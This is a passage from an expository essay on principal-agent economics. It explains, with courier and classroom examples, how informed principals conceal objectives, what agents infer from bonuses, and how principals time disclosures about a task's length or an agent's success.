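*Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (Balzer and Schneider, 2022) shows how to repair the argument. Before the courier decides, the client tells his lawyer how strong his case is and instructs her to make it public if and only if the courier refuses to settle. Refusal now leads to an informed trial worth 30 on average, so the courier gains nothing by refusing the common contract. Balzer and Schneider prove that inscrutability holds whenever such a device is available. In equilibrium nobody refuses, so the lawyer never releases anything and the client's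 secret is kept.

The result holds only if the lawyer cannot change the plan. If she could choose what to announce after hearing from the client, her announcement would be mere talk. The courier must also be unable to commit to ignoring the news. That seems a mild requirement, since anyone about to go to trial would want to hear it.

One also can't rely on the principle when several informed principals compete to influence the same agent, as Galperti (2012) shows in *Common Agency with Informed Principals*.

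### If she doesn't care what he wants

The copying argument implies that the principal can conceal his objective at signing, but it leaves open whether he gains by doing so. That depends largely on whether his information matters to the agent. Economists speak of private values if it doesn't and common values if it does. A trip to the warehouse costs the courier 4 euros whether the client is checking a delivery or planning a surprise party, so this example has private values, as does Savas and colleagues' model.

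Mylovanov and Tröger (2026) show in *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings* that, under private values, the agent cares only about the average of what the different kinds of principal would do. So if one kind treats her a little better than necessary, another can treat her a little worse. If the client offers 3 euros for either place, one who wants the bridge overpays by 1 euro and one who wants the warehouse underpays by 1.

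The client who wants the bridge won't make this offer, because he can offer 2 euros for the bridge alone. She will accept that whatever she believes about him, since the bridge costs her 2 euros. Only the client who wants the warehouse would then offer 3 euros for either, so she refuses him. In this example, the client gains nothing by concealing his goal.

Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that under private values the principal almost always does strictly better than if the agent knew his information. They describe the equilibrium as a market in which different kinds of principal trade slack in the agent's constraints, meaning the amount by which each kind treats her better than he has to. But their paper is mainly about people who dislike risk. An extra euro can then be worth more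 to one kind of principal than to another, so both can gain from a trade. If everyone cares only about the average amount of money, a euro is worth the same to every kind. Mylovanov and Tröger (2013) point out in *The Quasi-Linear Private-Values Case* that Maskin and Tirole's principal then uses the same contract as he would if his information were public.

Mylovanov and Tröger also found cases in which the principal gains by concealing the objective even though nobody minds risk. In a simplified version, the client and the courier each own half of a cargo bike. A half share is worth either 300 or 400 euros to her and either nothing or 1,000 euros to him. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. If she knew he wanted to sell his half, his best price would be 300 euros, which she would always accept, because at 400 she would buy only half the time. If she knew he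 wanted to buy her half, his best offer would be 400 euros, which she would always accept.

| What a half share is worth to her | Her gain if he sells at 300 | Her gain if he buys at 400 | Her average gain if she doesn't know which |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 euros | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 euros | 100 | 0 | 50 |

If she knows whether he wants to buy or sell, there is always a chance that she gains nothing from the deal, so he can't charge her a fee without risking a refusal. If she doesn't know, she expects to gain 50 euros whatever the bike is worth to her. He can therefore charge her just under 50 euros to sign a contract under which he will either sell at 300 or buy at 400, and he is almost 50 euros better off in either case. The best contract in Mylovanov and Tröger's model similarly combines a fee for taking part, an option for the principal to buy, and a resale at fixed prices.

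The gain from concealment arises because a courier who values the bike highly hopes the principal is selling, while one who values it less hopes the principal is buying. Mylovanov and Tröger prove that concealment gains the principal nothing if a rise in the agent's private value moves her payoff in the same direction whatever the outcome. In their trading model, concealment helps the principal if and only if both parties own part of the good. They also prove that, when the parties can pay each other, every kind of principal can offer the same contract, the one that would have been best on average before he learned his own information.

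### One harmful client in ten

Under common values, the purpose changes what the agent would accept. Suppose an errand costs the courier 2 euros in effort and that one client in ten has a harmful purpose, which would cost her another 10 euros. Perhaps the police would question her, or she would feel terrible about it. The errand is worth 20 euros to either kind of client, and she can't tell them apart. If both make the same offer, her expected cost is

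2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3,

so she accepts at 3 euros.

| | Common offer | Every client discloses his purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harmless client pays | 3 | 2 |
| A harmful client pays | 3 | 12 |
| Average payment | 3 | 3 |

The harmful client saves 9 euros by hiding his purpose. The nine harmless clients cover this, each paying 1 euro more than he would if he could prove his purpose. The courier breaks even on average, gaining 1 euro on each harmless errand and losing 9 on each harmful one. Whether agreeing to that gamble counts as consenting to the harm is an ethical question.

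If the errand were worth only 8 euros to the harmful client, disclosure would stop him because he wouldn't pay 12 for it. Under the common offer he goes ahead, gaining 8 euros from something that costs her 12, so concealment causes a net loss of 4 euros as well as redistributing money.

It can also drive harmless clients away. If the errand is worth 2.50 euros to them, they would pay 2 but not 3. They drop out, the courier realises that anyone still offering 3 is harmful, and she asks for 12.

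In the example of errands worth 20 euros, the common price doesn't have to be 3. Suppose all clients offer 7 euros, and the courier thinks that only a harmful client would offer less. She would turn down any surprise offer below 12 euros that she read as a sign of harm, so no client has a reason to try a lower price. Any common price from 3 to 12 euros can hold for the same reason. This fits the main result of Maskin and Tirole's 1992 paper on common values, as later work presents it. Each kind of principal can secure at least the best deal that the agent would accept whichever kind she thought she faced, which here means paying 12 euros. Under certain conditions, every feasible outcome that gives each kind at least that much is an equilibrium. Dosis (2019), in *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values*, derives conditions for finding the full set of equilibria and reports results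 that differ significantly from theirs.

Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) propose a way to choose among these equilibria. They think it implausible that a principal would be stuck with one offer when every kind of principal would prefer another that the agent would accept without changing her beliefs about him. If the price is 7 euros, the client could tell the courier, "I am offering 3 euros. Both kinds of client would gain from this, so you have no reason to think I am more likely to be harmful than before." A courier who accepts this reasoning will take the offer. If the price is already 3 euros, the client can't use the same argument to lower it, because a lower offer would also attract both kinds of client and wouldn't cover the courier's expected cost.

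Mylovanov and Tröger call a deviation backed by a speech of this kind a neologism. In many settings, no feasible outcome is safe from every neologism, so their solution, the neo-optimum, sets a weaker requirement. The outcome must be feasible, and every kind of principal must do at least as well as in some limit of safe payoffs, even if those payoffs are not feasible. They prove that a neo-optimum is always an equilibrium and that one exists in the broad class of problems Myerson studied. In the errand example, the only neo-optimum is the price of 3. Myerson had proposed a different solution, the neutral optimum, which is hard to compute. Every neutral optimum is also a neo-optimum. In their 2026 paper, Mylovanov and Tröger use this to connect Myerson's solution with Maskin and Tirole's for private values, which had been an open question since about 1990.

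Harmful and harmless clients want the same thing at the same price, so no offer can separate them. In other cases, a principal can reveal its type by doing something too costly for the other type to copy. Mylovanov and Tröger give an example in which the principal is a worker proposing a contract to an employer. With illustrative numbers, suppose the worker produces either 1 or 2, and a demanding task costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. If the more productive worker takes on the task for a wage of 2, the less productive worker gains nothing by copying her and accepts a wage of 1. The more productive worker nets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If neither takes on the task, both earn the average product, which is 1 + b when a share b of workers are the more productive type.

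The productive worker therefore prefers to conceal her type if more than half of workers are productive, and prefers to stand out if fewer are. The neo-optimum is whichever outcome she prefers. Even when she stands out, both kinds of worker can make the same offer: "I will choose between a wage of 1 without the task and a wage of 2 with it." The offer is inscrutable because both kinds make it, and the worker's later choice reveals whether she is productive.

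Agents don't always lose from a principal's private information. Deb and colleagues study a seller who knows something about the quality of her good, such as a house with hidden faults, and find that buyers sometimes do better than they would with an uninformed seller. An uninformed seller may set the price so high that only the keenest buyers pay it, and even they gain nothing. If her information makes it worth selling to less keen buyers too, she may lower the price for everyone. Buyers usually do best when the seller has some information, but not perfect information.

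### Proving a harmless purpose

A harmless client needs proof that he means no harm, such as documents or the word of someone the courier trusts, because a harmful client would also claim to be harmless. If proof costs nothing, the harmless client shows it and pays 2 euros instead of 3. Once every harmless client does this, only harmful clients show no proof, and the courier's price for clients without proof rises to 12 euros.

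When there are several degrees of harm, clients reveal theirs in stages. Suppose the extra cost to the courier is 0, 5 or 10 euros, with equal probability. She first charges clients who offer no proof 2 + 5 = 7 euros. The harmless ones would pay only 2 with proof, so they provide it. The average extra cost among the rest is then 7.50, so she raises the price without proof to 9.50. Clients whose extra cost is 5 then prove it and pay 7. Only the worst are left, and they pay 12. This process, which economists call unravelling, can stop partway if proof is expensive. If proof costs 3 euros, the harmless clients still provide it, since their total of 5 is less than 7, but those with an extra cost of 5 don't, since their total of 10 is more than 9.50.

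With only two kinds of client and one in ten harmful, let c be the cost of proof. Whether silence looks suspicious depends on c:

| Cost of proof | What harmless clients do | Price of silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 euro | Prove their purpose | 12 |
| Between 1 and 10 euros | Stay silent if the courier thinks silence is normal, prove their purpose if she thinks it is a bad sign | 3 or 12 |
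| More than 10 euros | Stay silent | 3 |

In the middle range of c, the courier's suspicion can be self-fulfilling. If she treats silence as a bad sign, a harmless client will pay 2 + c to have a proven errand done rather than 12 for a silent one, so only harmful clients stay silent. If c is 5, the harmless client pays 7 euros, including 5 for proof. Both kinds of client would be better off if she drew no conclusion from silence, so by Mylovanov and Tröger's standard the suspicious equilibrium is the implausible one. I'm not sure that argument would reassure a courier who had just read about the London warehouse fire.

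A client's purpose is harder to prove than most things about him. He can show who he is, and perhaps that he has no criminal record, but he can't easily show that he has no further plan for what the agent delivers. Some harmless clients also have good reason to keep their purpose secret. Someone arranging a surprise party can't prove it without spoiling the surprise, and a developer who proves that he only wants to build a theme park gives the landowners a reason to hold out for a higher price. Both could use an intermediary who checks the purpose and vouches only that it is harmless.

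How much partial disclosure of this kind helps depends on what the principal is hiding. The courier may wonder not only about the client's purpose but also whether the client will pay at all. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li 2026) studies principals who may break their promises, when only the principal knows how tempted he is to do so. The main example is a company that borrows from an investor and can either repay with interest or default and hand over its assets, whose value only the company knows. If the investor knew that the assets were worth at least 0.75 (in the model's units), the company would offer an interest rate of 50% and earn 0.25. If the investor thinks they may be worth as little as 0.3125, every company offers 25% and earns 0.1875, however unlikely that worst case is.

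This is harsher than the courier's price, which rises only in proportion to the share of harmful clients. A lower interest rate matters only to borrowers who plan to repay. So if some borrowers were going to default on a shared contract, the reliable ones could leave it by offering slightly less interest, provided the investor then trusted them fully. Li assumes the investor would, using a standard restriction on beliefs called the Intuitive Criterion. The only contracts that survive are ones that even the least reliable borrower would honour. Harmless clients can't set themselves apart with a similar offer, because a harmful client pays the courier the same 3 euros as a harmless one.

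In Li's model, disclosure helps a borrower only if it rules out the worst case. When a credit rating sorts borrowers into bands, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in her band. If a courier's agency vetted clients and sorted them into bands, it would help them more than the rating helps borrowers, because each client's price would depend on the average harm in his band.

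## What people read into the size of a reward

When harmful and harmless clients all offer 3 euros, the courier learns nothing from the amount. But people often draw conclusions from the size of an offer. A child whose parents promise her 50 euros for finishing a book may decide that the book is dull. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, work out when such a conclusion is correct.

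In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the agent knows the principal's objective, which is to get the task done. But the principal knows something the agent doesn't about the task or about him, such as how unpleasant the work is or how likely he is to succeed. He tries to infer this from her offer. They call this inference the "looking-glass self", a phrase they take from the sociologist Charles Cooley.

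### Why a larger bonus is bad news

Suppose the client wants the courier to take a parcel to a hilltop district where she has never ridden. He has sent other couriers there, so he knows how hard the climb is. She has only a colleague's remark to go on. Write c for what the climb costs her, θ for the probability that she delivers the parcel if she tries, V for what a delivery is worth to her without a bonus, and b for the bonus the client pays on delivery. Let σ stand for the impression the remark left on her, with higher values being more encouraging. She rides if

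θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | σ, b],

where the right-hand side is the cost she expects, given the remark and the bonus. The bonus appears on both sides because it adds to what she can earn but may also change her estimate of the climb.

The client gains W from a delivery, so he chooses b to maximise

θ × P(she rides, given b and c) × (W − b).

The principal doesn't know what the courier's colleague told her, but he knows that couriers tend to hear worse things about steep climbs than about gentle ones. If the climb is steep, he therefore expects her to need more persuading.

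Bénabou and Tirole's first proposition describes every equilibrium of this game except those in which the agent refuses to work whatever the principal offers. Its first part is that a larger bonus makes the agent more likely to work, because if 2 euros persuaded the courier as often as 4, no client would offer 4.

The client therefore also never offers less for a harder climb. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 euros to him. Raising the bonus from 2 euros to 4 cuts what he keeps from 8 euros to 6, so he gains only if it makes her more than a third more likely to ride. If the climb is gentle, she has probably heard good things about it, and the larger bonus might raise the probability from 90% to 98%, which isn't enough. If the climb is steep, it might raise the probability from 40% to 70%, which is enough to make the larger bonus worthwhile.

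The courier can work this out too, so a larger bonus makes her expect a more costly climb. In equilibrium, each bonus corresponds to a range of costs, and larger bonuses correspond to higher ranges. Suppose the client offers 2 euros for any climb that costs the courier up to 5 euros, and 4 euros for any climb that costs her more. Whatever her colleague told her about the road, a courier offered 2 euros expects the climb to cost at most 5 euros, and one offered 4 euros expects it to cost more than 5.

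The ranges can't shrink to single points. If every cost had its own bonus, she could work out the cost from the offer and would ignore her colleague. Every bonus the client used would then be certain to persuade her, so he would always choose the smallest. She can therefore infer some of what he knows from the amount, but not all of it.

Her lower opinion can outlast the bonus. If the client later asks her to make a similar trip without one, she is less willing than if he had never offered it. Bénabou and Tirole argue that experience may not correct her opinion, because she may have turned the job down, the ride may be harder on some days than others, and some benefits of a task take years to appear.

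Punishments work the same way. A parent who threatens a severe penalty for smoking reveals a fear that the child will enjoy it. The threat still deters the child if the parent is likely to find out, but a child who is sure of getting away with it learns only that smoking may be fun. The best bonus can even be negative, as in Bénabou and Tirole's example of Tom Sawyer, who charges other boys to whitewash a fence.

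When jobs repeat, the agent has a reason to seem reluctant, since a principal who thinks he lacks motivation will offer him more next time. The economist Anton Suvorov studied this in a two-period version of the model. He found that a principal who expects to deal with the agent in both periods knows he will get used to the bonus, so she starts with a smaller one than a principal who will be gone by the second period.

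### A teacher, a pupil and an exam

The theory gives similar results when the principal knows the agent's ability rather than the cost of the task. Suppose a teacher wants a pupil to prepare for a hard exam. Preparing costs the pupil 0.6, and a pass is worth 1 to each of them. With preparation, an able pupil has a 0.8 chance of passing and a less able one has a 0.4 chance. The teacher knows which type the pupil is, but the pupil has only his impression of how the practice papers went.

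If he knew too, the able pupil would prepare without a bonus, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.6. The less able pupil would need a bonus b, paid if he passes, with

0.4 × (1 + b) ≥ 0.6,

so the smallest bonus that works is 0.5.

The teacher can't keep to these offers when the pupil doesn't know his ability. If only able pupils got no bonus, every pupil without one would conclude that he was able and would prepare. She could then save money by offering the less able pupils nothing as well. But if she never offered a bonus, many less able pupils might give up. Bénabou and Tirole show that she offers able pupils nothing and may choose at random between 0 and 0.5 for the less able ones. (There are also equilibria with a small positive bonus in place of 0, but they don't survive a standard restriction on what the agent may believe after an unexpected offer.)

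She is willing to choose at random only if both offers are worth the same to her. With the bonus, a less able pupil always prepares, passes with probability 0.4 and leaves her 0.5 of the benefit, so she expects 0.2. Without it, she expects 0.4 times the probability that he prepares, which equals 0.2 only if that probability is one half.

How often she makes each offer depends on how well pupils can judge themselves. Suppose that half of them are able, and that a pupil's impression of the practice papers is a number σ between 0 and 1, with density 2σ for able pupils and 2(1 − σ) for the others. The equilibrium is then as follows:

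| Pupil | Bonus | How often the teacher offers it | How often he then prepares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Able | 0 | Always | 91% |
| Less able | 0 | 41% | 50% |
| Less able | 0.5 | 59% | Always |

A pupil who is offered a bonus of 0.5 knows that he is less able. A pupil who is offered no bonus raises the probability that he is able from 50% to 71%, before considering his own impression. Some less able pupils are also offered no bonus, so they are falsely encouraged.

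If more than about 71% of pupils are able, the teacher never offers a bonus, so what she offers is inscrutable. The less able pupils who give up would have prepared for a bonus of 0.5, but she does better without offering one.

In the example with equal numbers of each kind of pupil, a bonus raises a less able pupil's chance of passing from 20% to 40%. Yet only 40% of the pupils with a bonus pass, against 58% of those without one, because the teacher pays bonuses to the pupils who would otherwise do worst. An outsider who compared the two groups could easily conclude that bonuses do harm. Bénabou and Tirole therefore warn against judging rewards by a simple correlation with performance.

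### When the amount reveals nothing

Bénabou and Tirole also give a condition under which the principal's best offer says nothing about what she knows. Her private information must not affect her own payoff, and the agent must have no private signal that she has to guess at. She can then predict exactly how he will respond to each offer. Since neither his response nor her payoff depends on what she knows, the same offer is best for her in every case. (The requirement on her payoff can be slightly weaker. The pupil's ability does matter to the teacher, but it scales all her payoffs equally and so doesn't change which trade-off between bonus and effort suits her.)

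The errands with one harmful client in ten met this condition, because the errand was worth the same to both kinds of client and the courier had no information of her own. But if couriers sometimes hear rumours, and hear more of them about harmful clients, a harmful client has more reason to fear that his courier has been warned, and so more reason to raise his offer. If the offers differ, the higher ones then come from harmful clients.

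The theory concerns facts that affect how burdensome a task is for the agent or how likely the agent is to succeed, so it covers a hidden purpose only if the purpose changes one of these. An errand that could bring the courier a visit from the police, or that she would feel terrible about afterwards, carries a hidden burden, much like a steep hill. But the ride is equally burdensome whether the client wants a delivery checked or a surprise party arranged, so the size of his offer can't help her tell the two apart.

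In Savas and colleagues' model, the amounts are even less informative, because the agent can already calculate what it gives up by taking each paid action. The amounts become more informative if the client knows something about the map that the courier doesn't. If he offers 8 euros for a street that she thought would cost her 2, she has reason to think he has heard about roadworks or a more serious problem there.

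### Payments that are good news

A larger bonus is bad news for the agent only if the principal is more tempted to offer one when the task is unpleasant or the agent less able. Sometimes the opposite is true. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a manager on a fixed salary who is chosen to lead a new division and is then paid according to results. The company would be unlikely to give the job to someone it thought incompetent, so the new pay scheme is a sign of its confidence in the manager. A larger bonus can also be good news when talented agents learn more from a task, since a principal has little reason to pay an untalented agent to practise.

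A payment that doesn't depend on results can also show confidence in the agent. If the teacher gives an able pupil 0.2 in advance and no bonus, she expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If she did the same for a less able pupil and he took it as a sign that he was able, she would expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, the same as she gets from offering him the bonus of 0.5. She gains nothing by misleading him, so a pupil who receives the gift can believe that he is able. The gift therefore encourages him, even though the promise of 0.5 for a pass would discourage him. Bénabou and Tirole prove that there is an equilibrium of this kind if the agent's own signal is not too informative.

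They similarly distinguish rewards that a principal promises beforehand from rewards that she decides on afterwards. A child who unexpectedly gets a bicycle for working hard may learn that the work was difficult, or that his parents are proud of him. His parents had promised nothing, so the gift can't have been an attempt to steer him. But an unexpected reward can draw attention to something the principal wants to hide. If the client sends the courier a large tip after one particular ride, the courier may wonder what was special about it.

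### An experiment with two projects

Psychologists had been reporting for decades before the model appeared that rewards can reduce people's interest in a task. In a well-known experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, college students worked on an interesting puzzle, some for pay and some without. In a later free period, the paid students played with the puzzle significantly less than the unpaid ones. In another experiment, four-year-olds drew with felt-tip pens. Those promised a reward were less interested in the pens afterwards, while an unexpected reward had no effect.

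These results fit the theory but don't test it well. Suvorov (2019) points out in *Two experiments on the interaction of information, incentives and motivation* that the children and students had no clear idea of what the experimenter wanted or knew. There are also other explanations, such as rewards distracting people from the task. Bénabou and Tirole mention that people who are paid to solve problems tend to choose easier ones.

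*Bad News* (Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment designed to isolate what people infer from a reward. Suvorov, one of the team, gives the details in his lecture. In the experiment, 156 students in Moscow played in pairs, changing partners every round. In each round, an agent chose whether to work hard on a joint project. Hard work gave each partner another 30 points and cost the agent either 15 or 45, with equal probability. The principal knew the cost and could offer a 20-point bonus for hard work. She could also add a small fixed wage. The agent had only a private signal of the cost, which was correct 75% of the time.

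The bonus made working hard on the joint project worthwhile whatever the cost, so the agent's effort there couldn't show what he had inferred about the cost. The experimenters therefore also gave him a project of his own, which had the same cost but carried no bonus and didn't affect the principal. If he worked less on his own project after receiving a bonus for the joint one, he had probably taken the bonus as a sign that the cost was high.

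According to the theory, principals should never offer a bonus when the cost is low and should offer one two-thirds of the time when it is high. The students offered one 32% of the time when the cost was low and 80% of the time when it was high. A bonus was therefore weaker evidence than the theory predicts, but it was still bad news:

| What the agent sees | Probability that the cost is high, in theory | Probability given what principals actually did |
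| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus | 100% | 71% |
| No bonus | 25% | 23% |

The agents responded much as Bénabou and Tirole predicted. After a bad signal, a bonus raised the probability of hard work on the joint project by about 64 percentage points. The effect was smaller after a good signal. A bonus lowered the probability of hard work on the agent's own project by about 23 percentage points.

The participants also played 12 rounds in which the principal did not know the cost, so agents could infer nothing about it from her bonus. In these rounds, the bonus had no significant effect on agents' own projects. This is strong evidence that the drop in the other rounds came from what the agents inferred and not from a general dislike of bonuses.

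Agents still seem to have given the bonus too little weight. The probability of a high cost was 25% or 75% depending on their private signal, and 23% or 71% depending on whether they were offered a bonus, so the two were almost equally good evidence. But a good signal changed effort on the agent's own project by about 50 points, more than twice as much as a bonus did. People apparently find it easier to use a direct hint than to work out why someone is offering them money.

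Participants improved with practice. In the eight groups whose social attitudes the team had also measured, a bonus reduced effort on the agent's own project by 6 points in the first ten rounds, indistinguishable from no effect, and by 34 points in the last ten. But participants played both roles and saw the true cost after every round, so by the end an agent could have noticed that bonuses went with high costs without thinking about the principal's motives. A courier who gets a single strange offer has no such record, so she may respond more like participants did in the early rounds.

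The experiment was highly simplified. "Hard work" meant choosing an option and losing some points. The students earned about 13 dollars for an hour and a half, and because they changed partners every round, they couldn't build trust. Suvorov suggests repeating the test with real work and lasting relationships. He also notes that it left open whether principals take the bad news into account when they set a bonus.

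### Pay as a sign of danger

Ethics committees in medical research often worry that high payments will make volunteers overlook the risks of a study. In *Informative inducement*, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) tested whether volunteers instead take high payments as a sign of risk. In three experiments in 2007 and 2008, they described potentially risky studies to people from a nationwide online sample or a city in the northeastern United States, and varied the payment. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but also made them think the study was riskier.

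People offered more money also considered the information about the study more carefully, Cryder told St. Louis Public Radio. Even if an agent infers nothing from the size of a generous offer, it gives the agent a reason to look for what the principal is hiding.

What people infer from a payment depends on how they think the principal set it. In Relias Media's *High pay*, Cryder argues that researchers should tell volunteers whether the payment reflects the risk, because people otherwise assume that it does. A client could similarly tell the courier that he pays everyone well, but a client with a dangerous errand would be just as willing to say so.

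In some other work on clinical trials, however, people's estimates of risk did not vary with the payment. The participants in Cryder and colleagues' experiments were also only judging descriptions of studies, and someone about to take an experimental drug might read the leaflet more carefully whatever the payment.

Bénabou and Tirole cite a more dramatic example of incentives backfiring outside the laboratory. When the Swiss government was considering where to put a nuclear waste repository, a survey found that support among local citizens fell by half when the question included compensation. Some of them may have concluded that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Others may have been willing to accept the repository as a public duty and disliked being offered money for it. The fall in support alone isn't enough to distinguish these reasons.

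### Control as a sign of distrust

Agents may also infer what the principal thinks of them. In an experiment in *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), a principal could set a minimum level of performance before the agent decided how much to do for her. Their interests conflicted, so setting a minimum made sense if she expected him to do as little as possible. Most principals did not set one. When a principal did, agents took it as a sign of distrust and became less motivated to perform well.

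Later experiments have reproduced this effect, but it differs slightly from the one in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Their agent works less because he has learned something discouraging about the task or himself. Falk and Kosfeld's agent already knew what each choice would cost him, so he learned from a minimum only that the principal expected little of him, and he may have held back out of resentment. If the courier's client insists on tracking her every move, she may do only what he pays for, even if she doesn't know what the errand is about.

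### When incentives simply work

These findings don't mean that paying for performance usually backfires. Suvorov cites Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, where productivity rose by 44% after the company began paying workers by the piece. About half of the gain came from greater effort and the rest from changes in who worked there. Windscreen fitters know how hard their job is, and they can't infer anything about their own ability from a rate that applies to everyone. Bénabou and Tirole expect hidden costs to matter more where the agent knows less than the principal, as children often do at school and people do in unfamiliar jobs.

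A one-off errand for a stranger is unfamiliar in this sense, but the inference is harder than in the laboratory. In the Moscow experiment, every agent knew exactly how many points his effort was worth to the principal, so a bonus could only be a sign of the cost. The courier doesn't know what a delivery is worth to her client. If he offers her 50 euros to carry a small parcel across town, the parcel may be dangerous, or he may be rich and in a hurry.

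## Withholding the difficulty of the task or the terms of pay

A courier can try to guess how hard a job is from the size of the client's offer, but a client who knows the difficulty can also choose whether to tell her, either before she starts or partway through. Economists study this choice as a problem of information design, in which the principal commits to a rule for what the agent will learn and when. The agent knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion both when she receives a message and when she doesn't.

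In most of these models the agent knows that the principal wants something, usually more work, but the principal withholds a fact about the job or the pay. A careful agent's beliefs are still right on average, so if getting a message makes her more hopeful, not getting it must make her less hopeful. The principal can only choose when she will be too hopeful and when she will be too pessimistic.

### A list of four streets or twelve

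An agent may refuse a long task at the outset but be glad to finish it once she is partway through. Ely and Szydlowski (2020), in *Moving the goalposts*, show how a principal who knows the task's length can use this. To get the agent to start, he first makes her sufficiently optimistic that the task is short. If it is long, he tells her only once she has done enough that the rest is worth finishing.

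Suppose the client wants the courier to photograph the shops on a list of streets. The list has either 4 streets or 12, and only he knows which. Each street costs her 1 euro in effort, and he pays her 10 euros when she finishes. She therefore gains 6 euros from a short list and loses 2 on a long one, so she would turn down a list she knew was long.

If the list is long, ten streets remain after the first two, and the pay exactly compensates her for the work of finishing them. After three streets, she would rather finish than quit, because the work she has done, though she can't get it back, has left less to do. The client can therefore safely tell her how long the list is after the third street. He can't hide it after the fourth, because he must then either pay her or send her on to the other eight.

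She can foresee all this when she decides whether to start. If a list is long with probability q, she expects to gain

6(1 − q) − 2q = 6 − 8q,

so she starts if q is at most 0.75. Suppose nine lists in ten are long. If the client says nothing, she refuses. He can do better by admitting at the outset that some of the long lists are long. Out of every 100 lists, he admits this for 60 and gives the go-ahead for the other 30 long lists and all 10 short ones. A go-ahead then means a long list three times in four, which is just good enough for her to start.

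| What the client does | Lists finished, out of 100 | Courier's total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Always tells her the length at the start | 10 | 60 euros |
| Admits to 60 long lists and gives the go-ahead for the rest | 40 | 0 |

The extra work is at the courier's expense. She makes 60 euros on the short lists and loses 60 on the long ones she wouldn't have taken. The scheme also fails if the long list is too long. If it had 16 streets, she would still have 12 left at the point where a short list would have ended, and 10 euros wouldn't be enough to keep her working.

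### When it pays to wait

Delay doesn't always help the principal. In Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, the hidden fact is how much finishing the task is worth to the agent. The example is the head of a laboratory who knows whether a project would do much for a postdoctoral researcher's career. She can't pay him a bonus, so she has only information to motivate him with. Both of them see when the project succeeds. (In Ely and Szydlowski's model, as Liu points out, only the principal knows when the task is complete, and may keep the agent working after that.)

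Suppose good and bad projects are equally common. Working on a good one until it succeeds is worth 1 to the researcher, net of his effort, and working on a bad one is worth −2. If she tells him nothing, he doesn't start. She can instead make a single announcement, recommending every good project and half the bad ones. He then breaks even on average and starts whatever she recommends. Liu shows that this kind of announcement is best for her if she speaks only once.

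She could also promise to tell him the truth after a time T and say nothing until then. He would work on every project at first and drop the bad ones at T. Write p for the rate at which projects succeed and r for his discount rate. If p is the same for both kinds, working on a bad project until T costs him a fraction

1 − e^(−(p + r)T)

of the full loss of 2. He breaks even when this fraction is one half. With p = 0.5 a year and r = 0.1, T is about 14 months. What she gets from bad projects follows the same formula, but with her own discount rate:

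| Head's discount rate | Share of the bad projects' value she gets from one announcement | Share she gets by telling him after 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.1, the same as his | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7, so that a year's wait halves a result's value | 50% | 75% |

Waiting gets the principal more work from the agent early and less later, so it benefits her only if she is less patient than he is. Liu proves that when good and bad projects succeed at the same rate, waiting benefits her if and only if she is less patient.

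The other condition, which doesn't depend on patience, is that good projects tend to succeed sooner than bad ones. The researcher then grows more pessimistic with every month that passes without a result, and later news can keep him from giving up. An impatient head should still wait and then reveal everything, while a patient one should expose bad projects at random moments. Suppose good projects succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year and bad ones at 0.2. If the head exposes bad projects at a rate of 0.3 a year, both kinds produce news at a total rate of 0.5, so the researcher no longer learns anything from a month without news.

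An early hint works only if the principal knows something at the start. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, studies a project whose progress nobody can foresee, and lets the party doing the work control the information. A startup wants an investor to keep paying for as long as possible. If the project looks promising, the startup only has to promise to report success. If it doesn't, the startup must also promise to tell the investor by a fixed date if it has no prototype, because otherwise the investor would never start paying. The startup sets that date as late as the investor will accept.

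### A silent phase

Principals can also hide how well the agent is doing. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025), the principal wants as much effort as possible but can't see it. He sees only a single all-or-nothing success, which becomes more likely the longer the agent has worked. The agent learns of the success only if the principal tells him. Once he knows, he has nothing more to earn and stops working.

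Take a young lawyer on a trial year at a firm. A month of his effort is worth 1 to the firm and costs him 0.4, and while he works, success arrives at a rate of 0.1 a month. Let F(t) be the probability that he has succeeded by month t if he never rests, and f(t) the rate at which first successes arrive at that moment, as seen from the start. To keep him working until month T, the firm must offer a prize for success of at least

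0.4 × [1 − F(T)] / f(T) if it tells him of a success at once, and

0.4 / f(T) if it never tells him before the end.

For a full year, the prize is 4 for the informed lawyer and 13.3 for the uninformed one. The uninformed lawyer's prize has to be larger because by month 12 there is a 70% chance that he has already succeeded, in which case more work earns him nothing. In return, he keeps working after a success, when an informed lawyer would have stopped.

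Silence also gets more expensive as time passes. The prize that would just cover an uninformed lawyer's effort is 4 at the start, 6 after four months and 13.3 after twelve. But the firm can't let the prize rise, because he would secretly rest now and try later, when success pays more. It has to pay just as much for an early success as for a late one. Silence in any month therefore raises the prize for that month and every month before it, which Ely and colleagues call backward compounding. They prove that the firm should put all its silence at the beginning and then switch to telling him of a success as soon as it happens.

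With a constant success rate, the silent phase ends at t when e^(0.1t) = (1 − c)/c, where c is the monthly cost of effort. For c = 0.4, t is just over four months. The prize is 6 for a success in the silent phase and 4 for a later one.

| Feedback over a year | Expected months of work | Expected prize money | Firm's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 6.99 | 2.80 | 4.19 |
| Silence for four months, then immediate | 7.71 | 3.46 | 4.25 |
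| Silence all year | 12 | 9.28 | 2.72 |

The best scheme gains the firm only about 1% here, while complete silence would cost it a third of its profit. A silent phase is worth more when the lawyer's effort cost is low. If that cost is 0.25 a month, the silent phase lasts eleven months and raises the firm's gain by 19%. If it is 0.5 or more, the firm shouldn't use a silent phase.

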